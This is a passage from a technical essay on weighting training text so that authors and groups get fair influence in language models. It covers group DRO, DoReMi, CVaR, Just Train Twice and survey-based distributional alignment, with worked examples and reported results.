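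Manipulators can also let an address age before using it, or take over an old one. In Bing's search results, He and Govindan found 1,669 mostly machine-written sites whose addresses had archived pages from before 2023. About a third of these addresses had been parked, barely used or inactive for years before coming back into use. One had belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later carried generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. An address's age is therefore weak evidence that its current author has a publishing history.

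Links from other sites are another possible measure of reputation. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites and 27.5% of pages on the least connected. Giving poorly connected sites less weight would reduce the influence of some AI text, but people wrote nearly three quarters of the pages on those sites, and much of that writing comes from the personal sites and local organisations that equal weighting is supposed to help.

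Grouping texts by wording places the least burden on newcomers and anonymous writers, because it requires no names or history. It fails when a publisher rewords each copy, but payment details can reveal some of those publishers. In a study by He and Govindan, 17.3% of mostly machine-written sites with advertising accounts shared an account with another site, compared with 8.8% of the other sites with advertising accounts. Bloggers who don't run advertising would have nothing extra to disclose.

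The safest approach at present is probably to group documents by shared wording and advertising accounts, then cap each group. A newcomer's text would keep its ordinary weight without any proof of identity. Publishing under extra names would help only publishers with more text than the cap allows, whereas under an author-balanced loss it would help anyone with a few sentences to post.

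## Protecting the worst-served group with group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, measures the model's loss on each group of texts during training and gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses. Deduplicating, capping or balancing a corpus, by contrast, does not require checking how well the model predicts anyone's writing. The groups can be regions, dialects, languages or sources, so each text needs a group label but not an author's name.

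### The objective and the update rule

Write L_g(θ) for the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ. Group DRO minimises the largest of these losses instead of their token-weighted average:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

One way to do this is to find the worst groups at each step and train only on those. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, used a version of this approach, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found it unstable in some settings. They change the weights gradually instead. Every group has a weight q_g, and after each batch the software applies

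q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η · L_h)

where the step size η controls how quickly the weights react. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the weighted loss Σ_g q_g · L_g. In their experiments, training took about as long as usual (within 5%).

Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 4.0, and η is 1. The table shows how the weights change if the losses stay the same.

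| Group | Loss | exp(loss), relative to group A | Weight after one step | Weight after two steps | Weight after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| B | 3.2 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| C | 4.0 | 2.72 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Only the differences between losses affect the weights, so adding 1 to all three losses would change nothing. In a real run, the loss on group C would usually fall as its weight rose, and C's weight would stop growing relative to B's once their losses were equal. If training settles, the groups that keep weight all have the same loss, and any group with a lower loss has almost none.

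### Why this is not one person, one vote

Under group DRO, a group's weight depends on its loss, not its size. If group A has 900,000 authors and group C has 10,000, each author in C counts about 245 times as much as each author in A after one step. A change that raised A's loss from 3.0 to 3.8 in order to lower C's from 4.0 to 3.9 would even count as an improvement under this objective. Giving the worst-served group this priority may be reasonable for a speech recogniser that barely works for speakers of one dialect, but it is harder to defend when the majority loses a lot and the minority gains almost nothing.

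A group can't gain weight by publishing more of the same kind of text, because L_g is an average. Authors within a group still have unequal influence, as they do under equal regional weights.

Group DRO is less sensitive than equal regional weighting to where the borders are. In the earlier example of two regions, dividing the North into nine provinces that all wrote alike would not change the ideal model under group DRO, because the highest loss would be the same. If the model predicted one province much worse than the others, the division would reveal a high loss that the northern average had hidden.

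Group DRO can also change a model's default answers. In the earlier two-type example, type A authors always answer "yes" and type B authors always answer "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, its loss is −ln p on type A's answer and −ln(1 − p) on type B's. Group DRO minimizes the larger of these losses, so it sets p to 50%, compared with 90% under volume weights and 10% under an author-balanced loss. The result would be the same if one type outnumbered the other a million to one.

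### When a hard group takes the weight

The 50% result assumes that the two types' documents are otherwise equally predictable. Suppose instead that each document has 1,000 tokens, and that type B's are harder by 0.01 nats per token because they contain more names and numbers. This adds 10 nats to the loss on each type B document. Although the extra loss has nothing to do with the yes-or-no question, group DRO reduces type B's loss by making "no" almost certain, and the probability of "yes" falls to about 0.005%.

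Oren and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Their groups were topics in a mixture of news and Yelp reviews, and training on raw losses focused almost entirely on hard topics such as long news stories. To fix this, they subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of how hard the topic is for a model trained on it, which gives the excess loss.

The next table adds a reference model to the three-group example. Group C might consist of parts lists, which no model predicts well.

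| Group | Loss | Reference model's loss | Excess loss | Weight from the raw loss | Weight from the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| B | 3.2 | 2.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.95 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Group B now gets the most weight because it has the most room for improvement. The weights are also much closer together after one step, but they would spread apart if the excess losses stayed the same. After ten steps, B would have 82% of the weight.

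Oren and colleagues tested this on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Adding 4.5 million news sentences raised it to 43, even though all the original reviews were still in the training data. The robust method, using ten automatically identified topics, lowered it by 5.5 points, about half of the increase.

They also limited the weights. In this test, no topic's weight could rise above five times its share of the corpus or fall below a tenth of it. Such limits are useful protection against a group that is hard for reasons the reference model doesn't capture.

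The choice of reference model can undo the protection. In the two-type example, a separate reference for each type predicts that type's answer perfectly, and group DRO gives "yes" a probability of 50%. But a single reference trained on the whole corpus gives "yes" 90%. Its loss of 2.3 nats on type B's answer counts as unavoidable difficulty, so a model that also gives "yes" 90% has no excess loss on either type, even though it still neglects type B.

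Separate references can give small groups too little weight. Oren and colleagues used very simple references, which predicted each word from the one before, and note that a reference can be inaccurate as long as the error is the same for every group. But a small group's reference will tend to be worse because it has less text to learn from, and its higher loss makes the group look inherently difficult.

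Very small groups also make group DRO sensitive to noise. When Oren and colleagues dropped the topics and protected any sufficiently large set of sentences, perplexity rose above 80 because the worst sentences were garbled. Treating each author as a group could have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 authors are equally easy to predict, but each measured loss has a random error of about 0.3. The highest measured loss would then be about 1.0 above average by chance, and a single step with η = 1 would give that author about 2.6 times the typical weight.

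*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a partial remedy called DORO, which discards a fraction of the examples with the highest losses. This removes garbled text, but it could also remove the most distinctive writing in a rare dialect. A developer would need to read a sample of the discarded examples.

### Models that memorise their training text

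Group DRO can also fail because the model fits its training data too well. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three classification tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, for example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model that relies on the background does well on average but badly on waterbirds on land.

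With standard settings, the models classified nearly every training example correctly, with or without group DRO. Every group's training loss was then close to zero, so group DRO had no worst group to favour. The models still made many mistakes on new examples from the rare groups. Group DRO worked much better when training stopped early, before the model had memorised the data.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
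|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour in photographs of celebrities | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

These accuracies are for new examples from the worst group. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by at most 2.8 points. A strong penalty on large parameters, another common way to prevent memorisation, gave similar gains on the two image tasks but did not help on the sentence task.

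A model can have a low training loss on a small group and still do badly on new examples from it. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. The added term is ten times as large for a group of 56 examples as for a group of 5,600. With the strong penalty, adding this term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

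After tuning, sampling equally from every group came fairly close to group DRO on the image tasks. On the sentence task, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, below the 66.4% from ordinary training and far below the 77.7% from group DRO. The model had apparently memorised the rarest group at the expense of the others, so giving groups equal weight doesn't guarantee that the worst-served group benefits.

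Memorisation should matter less in language model pretraining, where a model may train on most text only once or twice. It could still be a problem for a dialect with little text, since raising its weight means repeating the same pages many times. The training loss on those pages would fall, and group DRO would reduce the dialect's weight even though the model had not learned to predict new text in it. Measuring each group's loss on text kept out of training would avoid this.

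### DoReMi and the choice of sources

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO to choose a training mixture rather than to train the final model. Their groups were the 22 sources in the Pile, such as Wikipedia, arXiv and a general web crawl. They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the Pile's default mixture. They then trained a second model of the same size with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model, and averaged each source's weight over the run. Finally, they sampled text in proportion to those averages and trained a model with 8 billion parameters in the ordinary way. The two small models together needed 8% as much computation as the large one.

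The new model scored an average of 6.5 percentage points higher across five tasks than the same model trained on the default mixture, and it matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its loss was lower on all 22 sources, including those whose weight had been reduced, and the loss on the worst source fell from 1.71 to 1.46. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model needs few examples from very predictable sources and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable ones, while text in between helps it with everything else.

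The new mixture was far from equal.

| Source | Default share | Share chosen by DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| arXiv papers | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Medical papers from PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |

Applying the formula for the effective number of authors to all 22 sources gives 11.7 for the default mixture and 2.6 for DoReMi's. Protecting the worst-served source is therefore a different aim from spreading weight evenly among sources. Authors' influence didn't necessarily become less equal, because far more people write web pages than philosophy papers.

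The weights also don't reliably show which sources a model neglects. When Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure with small models of 1 billion parameters, it raised the weight of a different web collection, OpenWebText, the most. Both mixtures improved the 8-billion-parameter model, so quite different weights can work.

The models trained directly with group DRO were less successful. The 280-million-parameter model beat an ordinary model of its size on 19 of the 22 sources, but the 1-billion-parameter model did worse than an ordinary model on all 22, with a loss of 2.11 instead of 1.94 on the worst source. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause was multiplying each source's loss by its weight instead of changing how often the model trained on that source. This fits Li and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that multiplying losses makes training noisier. For now, it seems safer to use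 group DRO to find the weights and then train the final model by sampling sources according to those weights.

### Comparison with equal shares

The Pile's default mixture, which its builders chose by judgement, may have been easy to beat. Xie and colleagues also compared DoReMi with giving each source an equal share, on a collection with eight sources. The first round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy as equal shares. Only a second round, with a new reference model trained on the mixture from the first round, did better.

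Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, used equal shares as the baseline for a wider comparison. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of two, three or seven sources and measured average perplexity across the sources. None of the existing methods they tested beat equal shares every time.

| Method | Combinations in which it beat equal shares | Worst change in perplexity compared with equal shares |
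|---|---|---|
| Skill-It | 5 of 6 | +0.6 |
| Trying ten mixtures and keeping the best | 4 of 6 | +0.5 |
| Data Mixing Laws | 4 of 6 | +1.6 |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 | +6.9 |
| DoGE | 1 of 6 | +1.8 |

DoReMi lowered perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 when it helped, and raised it by 5.3 and 6.9 in its two worst cases, both of which included code from GitHub. Chen and colleagues attribute the uneven results to poor estimates of how training on one source affects the loss on the others. DoReMi doesn't account for these effects when setting its weights. Chen and colleagues' method, Aioli, estimates them during the run by briefly training more heavily on each source in turn. It achieved lower perplexity than equal shares in all six cases, though only by 0.27 on average.

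The comparison measured the average across sources rather than the highest loss, so it doesn't settle whether group DRO protects the worst-served group. It also used much smaller models than the DoReMi experiments did. Still, it weakens the case for DoReMi as a general way to improve a model and supports trying equal shares first, since they need no extra training runs.

*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's weights can swing widely when the small model goes through the data only once. The weights may not settle until the model has trained on a large part of the pretraining corpus, which would remove much of the saving from using a small model.

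### Recent uses: mostly tasks, not people

Recent research on language models has applied group DRO mainly to post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the groups are difficulty levels. The software sorts mathematics problems by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts, and regroups them as the model improves. Giving more weight to groups with high losses raised the share of test problems solved within eight attempts from 56.3% to 63.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters had relative gains of 9 to 10%.

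Panaganti and colleagues calculate the weights from a running average of recent losses, so that one unlucky batch has little effect. They show that exponential weights of this kind approximately minimise

(1/η) · ln Σ_g exp(η · L_g)

which is a smoothed version of the highest loss. With G groups, it exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(G)/η. For the losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 4.0, with η = 1, it is 4.60, and its gradient gives the groups the weights 0.20, 0.25 and 0.55 from the first step of the worked example. If the losses stay the same, so do these weights, whereas repeating the original update keeps shifting weight to group C.

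Running averages helped in a small test on another set of mathematics problems. A version of group DRO based on fixed classes of problem raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 37.7%, but its weight became concentrated on about 12 groups. The version with running averages kept about 24 groups in use and raised worst-group accuracy to 39.6%.

The groups in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) are datasets and types of task, such as programming, multilingual and science questions. "Minimax regret" here measures how far the model's worst loss during training exceeds the lowest worst-case loss that any model could achieve. The group with the highest loss changed about 41 times per 1,000 steps on average when models trained on example answers. To keep up without testing the model on every group at every step, the software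 draws each batch from the group with the highest score. A group's score is its recent average loss plus a bonus that grows the longer the group goes unsampled.

Zang and colleagues compared their method with drawing equally from all sources in six settings, using models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their method raised accuracy on the worst source by 1.4 to 7.0 percentage points in all six, while average accuracy rose in three and fell slightly in the others. In five of the six settings, it had the highest worst-source accuracy of all the methods tested. Zang and colleagues mention that sources of preference data may represent different populations of annotators, but their experiments divided the data by task.

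*TPO* (2026) extends training on preference comparisons to allow for wrong preference labels, unfamiliar prompts and changes in group weights. Its formulas work for any division of the data, so the groups could be people or tasks.

*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) studies groups of people, but they are the people a sentence mentions, not those who write it. The researchers fine-tuned older BERT-family models on template sentences about gender, race, religion and other traits, then measured how often the models preferred a stereotype to its opposite, with 50% as the ideal. In one set of tests, plain group DRO lowered the figure for RoBERTa from 65.1% to 58.6% but raised it slightly for BERT, from 59.2% to 59.8%. Their own variant, which finds groups automatically and focuses on the hardest examples in each, brought both models below 55%. These tests measure how a model describes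 people and can't show whether it predicts their writing any better.

Work on groups of people would also have to allow for unrepresentative samples. A developer may have text from only a few hundred websites for a dialect, and the people who wrote it may not be typical of the dialect's speakers. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that protects against the worst mixture of groups and also against plausible changes within each group. The researchers tested it on financial data with a small network, so how much computation it would add to language model training is unknown.

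A developer with regional labels could already test group DRO with fairly little compute. They would train one small reference model per region, each on the same amount of text so that none is weaker merely for lack of data. They would then run group DRO on another small model, capping each region's weight at perhaps five times its share of the corpus, and use the average weights from that run to sample training text for a larger model. The fairest comparison would be with a model trained on equal amounts of text from each region, judged by loss on new text from the worst-served region.

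## Robust training when no group labels exist

Without the group labels that group DRO needs, a developer can still rank texts by loss and train on the fraction with the highest losses, which should include many texts from any group the model predicts poorly. The average loss on that fraction is an upper bound on the average loss of any group at least as large. But the method does almost nothing for a single author, and the texts with the highest losses are often noise.

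### A guarantee for every large group

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. If ten texts have losses of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 4.0 and 5.0, the mean over all ten is 3.06, and CVaR at α = 0.2 is the mean of the two highest, 4.5. To reduce CVaR, the software can calculate the losses in each batch and train only on the fraction α with the highest losses.

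Any group that makes up at least α of the data has an average loss no higher than CVaR. To see why, take a group g with average loss L_g, and select its hardest texts until they make up a fraction α of the whole dataset. Call their average loss H_g. Leaving out a group's easier texts can't lower its average, so H_g is at least L_g. And no set of that size can have a higher average than the worst α of all texts, so H_g is at most CVaR. Therefore

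L_g ≤ H_g ≤ CVaR_α

The proof doesn't depend on who belongs to the group, so the bound covers every large enough group at once, including groups nobody has thought of.

The bound can still be too loose to help. In the earlier two-type example, only type B authors, who write 10% of the documents, answer "no". If the documents are otherwise equally predictable, training an ideal model on the worst 10% sets the probability of "yes" to 50%, as group DRO does with labels. But real documents differ in difficulty for many other reasons. If those reasons determine which documents are in the worst 10%, about 90% of that set is still by type A authors, and the probability of "yes" stays near 90%.

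### Why single authors get no useful protection

The guarantee depends on how much text a group has, so it favours prolific writers. In the invented corpus of 1,100 authors, setting α to 5% covers each of the ten prolific authors individually, but covers the thousand occasional authors only as a group, since each of them wrote just 0.014% of the text.

A weaker bound applies to an author a whose share s of the text is less than α. The total loss on that author's text can't exceed the total loss on the worst α, so

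L_a ≤ (α / s) · CVaR_α

For an author who wrote one millionth of the text, with α at 10% and a CVaR of 4, the bound is 400,000 nats per token. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.4 nats per token.

Setting α to one millionth would restore the guarantee but make training impractical. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that the number of gradient calculations needed to minimise CVaR grows in proportion to 1/α, and that no method can do better in the worst case. Their proofs cover simpler problems than neural networks, but language model training would face the same difficulty. One millionth of a batch of 1,000 texts is less than one text, so the software would train on only the hardest text in each batch.

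A developer with author labels could rank authors instead of texts. The guarantee would then cover any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the authors, however little its members wrote.

### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, introduced this approach to protecting unlabelled groups. They were concerned about a feedback loop in products that developers retrain on their users' data. People whom the model serves badly are more likely to leave, so the next version has less of their data and serves the remaining members of their group even worse. If a group has u users and an average loss of L, its size in the next round is

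u · ν(L) + b

where ν(L) is the fraction who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b is the number of newcomers. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and a classifier that served both well. Chance made one group slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the smaller group supplied almost none of the data.

To prevent this, they minimised a close relative of CVaR. For a chosen threshold η, it averages

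max(ℓ_i − η, 0)²

over all examples, where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. Training then ignores examples with losses below η and gives the others more weight the further they are above it. The full objective also bounds the loss of any large enough group, but Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, prove that this bound is never tighter than CVaR.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on an autocomplete system. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated demographics into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained ten models to predict each word from the one before, using five mixtures of the two dialects. Half the models were trained the ordinary way and half with the robust method. Crowdworkers then retyped ten tweets in one dialect with a model's suggestions, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and reported whether they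 would use the system again. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate users joining and leaving.

For the minority dialect, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the fraction of users who stayed from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect. If b newcomers join each round and a fraction ν of users stay, a group's size settles at b/(1 − ν), so the higher retention would eventually double the number of minority-dialect users.

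The researchers chose which dialect each worker typed, so the experiment doesn't show how the dialect's own speakers would have responded. The feedback loop is also less relevant to web text, because people don't stop publishing when a language model predicts their writing badly.

Noise and deliberate sabotage can look just like a neglected group, a large problem that Hashimoto and colleagues left open. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated it on a small dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both CVaR and Hashimoto's objective gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training. Both methods became stable when the researchers removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst. The methods became unstable again when 20% of the remaining examples were given wrong labels. Zhai and colleagues' remedy, described earlier, is to discard the very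 hardest examples first.

### From sentences to topics

Oren and colleagues had the same problem with news and Yelp reviews. Training on the sentences with the highest loss favoured garbled text, so they trained on the topics with the highest loss instead.

They found the topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, and assigned each sentence to its most likely topic. Their algorithm ranks the topics by excess loss and gives the worst one a weight of up to 1/α times its share of the corpus. It continues down the list until the weights add up to 1. If α is 0.2, the worst topic makes up 10% of the corpus and the second worst makes up 30%, each gets half of the weight.

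The method also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. On Yelp reviews, it did nearly as well as a version that used each sentence's true source as its label. But it can raise perplexity when no group needs protecting. With no news in the training data, setting α to 0.2 raised perplexity on reviews by about 2 points.

The published examples suggest that the robust model improved mainly on typical reviews. It did better on sentences praising the food and service, while the ordinary model did better on sentences about an accident or a restaurant's location. Protecting a topic may therefore do little for people who write about it in an unusual way.

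### Tests on larger language models

Both experiments are early and used models that are tiny by current standards. In the later paper *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025) report that training only on the hardest half of the examples, which is CVaR with α = 0.5, performs poorly. They had more success with a milder rule that reduces the weight of easy texts but stops increasing the weight once a text is moderately hard, so that outliers can't dominate.

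This rule raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on 19 tasks from 49.8 to 51.1, but it might help some authors and hurt others. In a test with a much smaller model and seven sources, the loss fell from 4.27 to 4.20 on the hardest source, the web corpus C4, and rose from 1.66 to 1.72 on the easiest, code from GitHub.

Work on a related measure suggests that the right weighting may depend on the stage of training. Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, scored each text by how strongly training on it would change the model's prediction of that same text. Sentences with scrambled words scored high, but so did ordinary text from an unfamiliar domain, so the score can't separate noise from neglected writing. The researchers trained better multilingual models by favouring high-scoring text early and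 low-scoring text later.

Favouring easier sources can also improve test results. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weighted each source by the inverse square root of its loss, which is roughly the opposite of prioritising the sources with the highest loss. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way on 240 billion tokens gained an average of 7.8 points on five benchmarks. Four of the five test mathematics or programming, so the gain is weak evidence of better general ability. None of these three studies measured results for the worst-served group of people.

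### Using early mistakes or clusters as groups

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) find neglected examples by training an ordinary model briefly and checking which training examples it gets wrong. They then repeat those examples and train a second model on the enlarged dataset. They compared this method with CVaR and with Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one to identify hard examples. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for the three tasks described in the previous section and for detecting toxic comments.

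| Method | Group labels in the training data | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | No | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

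Just Train Twice closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, but its average accuracy was 4.2 points below the best method's. It may have beaten CVaR partly because it chooses the hard examples once, by taking the first model's mistakes, while CVaR chooses them again at every step. On Waterbirds, 19% of the first model's mistakes came from the worst group, while the share among CVaR's chosen examples varied between 1% and 10%.

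The method doesn't transfer directly to language models, because even a very good model often fails to guess the next token. A developer would instead have to repeat texts with a high excess loss under the early model, and some of those texts would be noise.

All the results in the table also depended on group labels outside the training data. Liu and colleagues chose settings such as the length of training by checking accuracy on the worst group in a separate, labelled validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on hair colour. CVaR's fell to 62.0% and 36.1%.

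Clustering has a similar weakness. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) notes that most methods of this kind guess each example's group and then apply something like group DRO, which exposes them to the labelling errors discussed earlier. Someone must also choose the number of clusters and α. Oren and colleagues could match α to the share of reviews in the mixture because they had built the mixture.

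Some methods avoid group labels even for tuning. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters images by their visual features and chooses the settings that work best for the worst cluster. It outperformed other label-free methods on three image datasets. When the method in *Just Mix Once* (2022) was tuned only for average accuracy, it scored about 5% lower on one image dataset than Just Train Twice tuned on labelled groups. Neither result shows that these methods would work for text.

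But a small labelled set may be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, and 82.2% on hair colour with 993. A developer working with web text could have people label about 1,000 documents by dialect or region, keep those documents out of training, and use them to choose α, the number of topics and when to stop. A random sample of that size would contain only about ten documents in a dialect that makes up 1% of the corpus, so the developer would need to search for more. This tuning can help only the groups that someone thought to label, whereas CVaR was appealing because it covered the others too.

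## Training a model to match a population's spread of opinion

The earlier remedies reweight existing text. The fourth trains the model to match the spread of opinion in a survey, so it can include people who publish nothing and needs no author labels. But surveys cover only some subjects, and the usual training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot works against this goal by concentrating the model's answers on one view.

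### The target and the distance from it

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this aim distributional pluralism. A model meets it if, for a given prompt x, it is as likely to give each answer y as a chosen population is:

P_model(y | x) ≈ P_population(y | x)

For example, Pew Research Center asked Americans what priority the federal government should give to spending more on education. The table compares their answers, as Jo (2026) reports them in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, with those of a hypothetical model.

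| Answer | Public | Model | Public, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% | 90% | 53.8% | 90% | 36.2 points |
| Important, but not a top priority | 34.0% | 8% | 87.8% | 98% | 10.2 points |
| A lower priority | 8.2% | 1% | 96.0% | 99% | 3.0 points |
| Should not be done | 3.9% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the public's. Here they would have to move an average of 0.494 steps. Dividing by the three steps between the ends of the scale gives a distance of 0.165, where 0 is a perfect match. The model's top answer is also the public's, but the model gives the other three answers a combined 10%, while 46% of the public chose them.

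Balancing authors reaches this target only if writers resemble the population. If a fraction f of people write, the balanced answer differs from the population's by

(1 − f) · (share of writers who say "yes" − share of non-writers who say "yes")

In the earlier example, with one writer in every ten people and evenly split non-writers, the error is 0.9 × (10% − 50%), so the estimate is 36 percentage points too low. Pollsters try to avoid this error by sampling the whole population and then weighting respondents to match its known make-up. Surveys still miss people who refuse to take part, but their designers try to measure who is missing.

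### Post-training narrows the answers

Even if a developer balanced the corpus perfectly, post-training might undo that balance. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with instruction-tuned versions from the same developers. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model's answers and people's answers to questions from international surveys. On this measure too, 0 is a perfect match. The last column is for the paper's own training method, which I return to below.

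| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets, instruction tuning increased the divergence in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception involved random draws from an urn, not opinions.

Part of the reason lies in the mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying from the base model. If r is the reward and β sets how weak that penalty is, the ideal result is

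π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained reward models on labels that favoured one side of a cultural value in 75% of questions. For one value, the typical gap in reward between the two sides was 0.23. If β is 20, that gap multiplies the odds by about 99, so a model that started evenly split would give the favoured side 99% of the time.

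The same factor would largely erase the effect of author weights in the earlier two-type example. Equal weights gave "no" a probability of 90% and volume weights gave it 10%. If the reward is 0.23 higher for "yes" than for "no", those probabilities fall to 8.3% and 0.1%.

Training a model simply to imitate example answers can also narrow its output, even without RLHF. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that adding more examples reduced the variety of meanings in a model's output. Larger models lost more variety after post-training, although larger base models were no less varied than small ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 models through each stage and found that the same training method had different effects depending on the data used before it. A developer who wants to keep a spread of opinion therefore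 has to look at the example answers as well as the algorithm.

Users may not be able to recover the lost views by asking for them. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favour one side of six cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. On the questions they failed, they usually couldn't identify which answer belonged to which side. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training mixes many aims. The damage was also repairable. After further training on matching answers to viewpoints, Llama 3.1 followed instructions to take either side on 95% of questions, while still favouring the trained side by default on 90%.

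So if authors are given equal influence only in pretraining, the effect is easily lost. It changes what the base model learns about different people's views, but later training stages largely determine which view the model expresses by default.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

The most direct remedy is to train on the survey results themselves. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used 3,229 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. Each prompt described one of 22 groups, such as people living in the South, and then asked a multiple-choice question. Training minimised the average, over questions and groups, of

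Σ_y P_group(y | x) · ln[P_group(y | x) / P_model(y | x)]

This is the KL divergence used earlier to compare author weights. It is large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose, so the model can't do well by learning only the majority view.

The researchers then tested the models on Pew questions about other topics and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives Wasserstein distances.

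| Model | Pew, before | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

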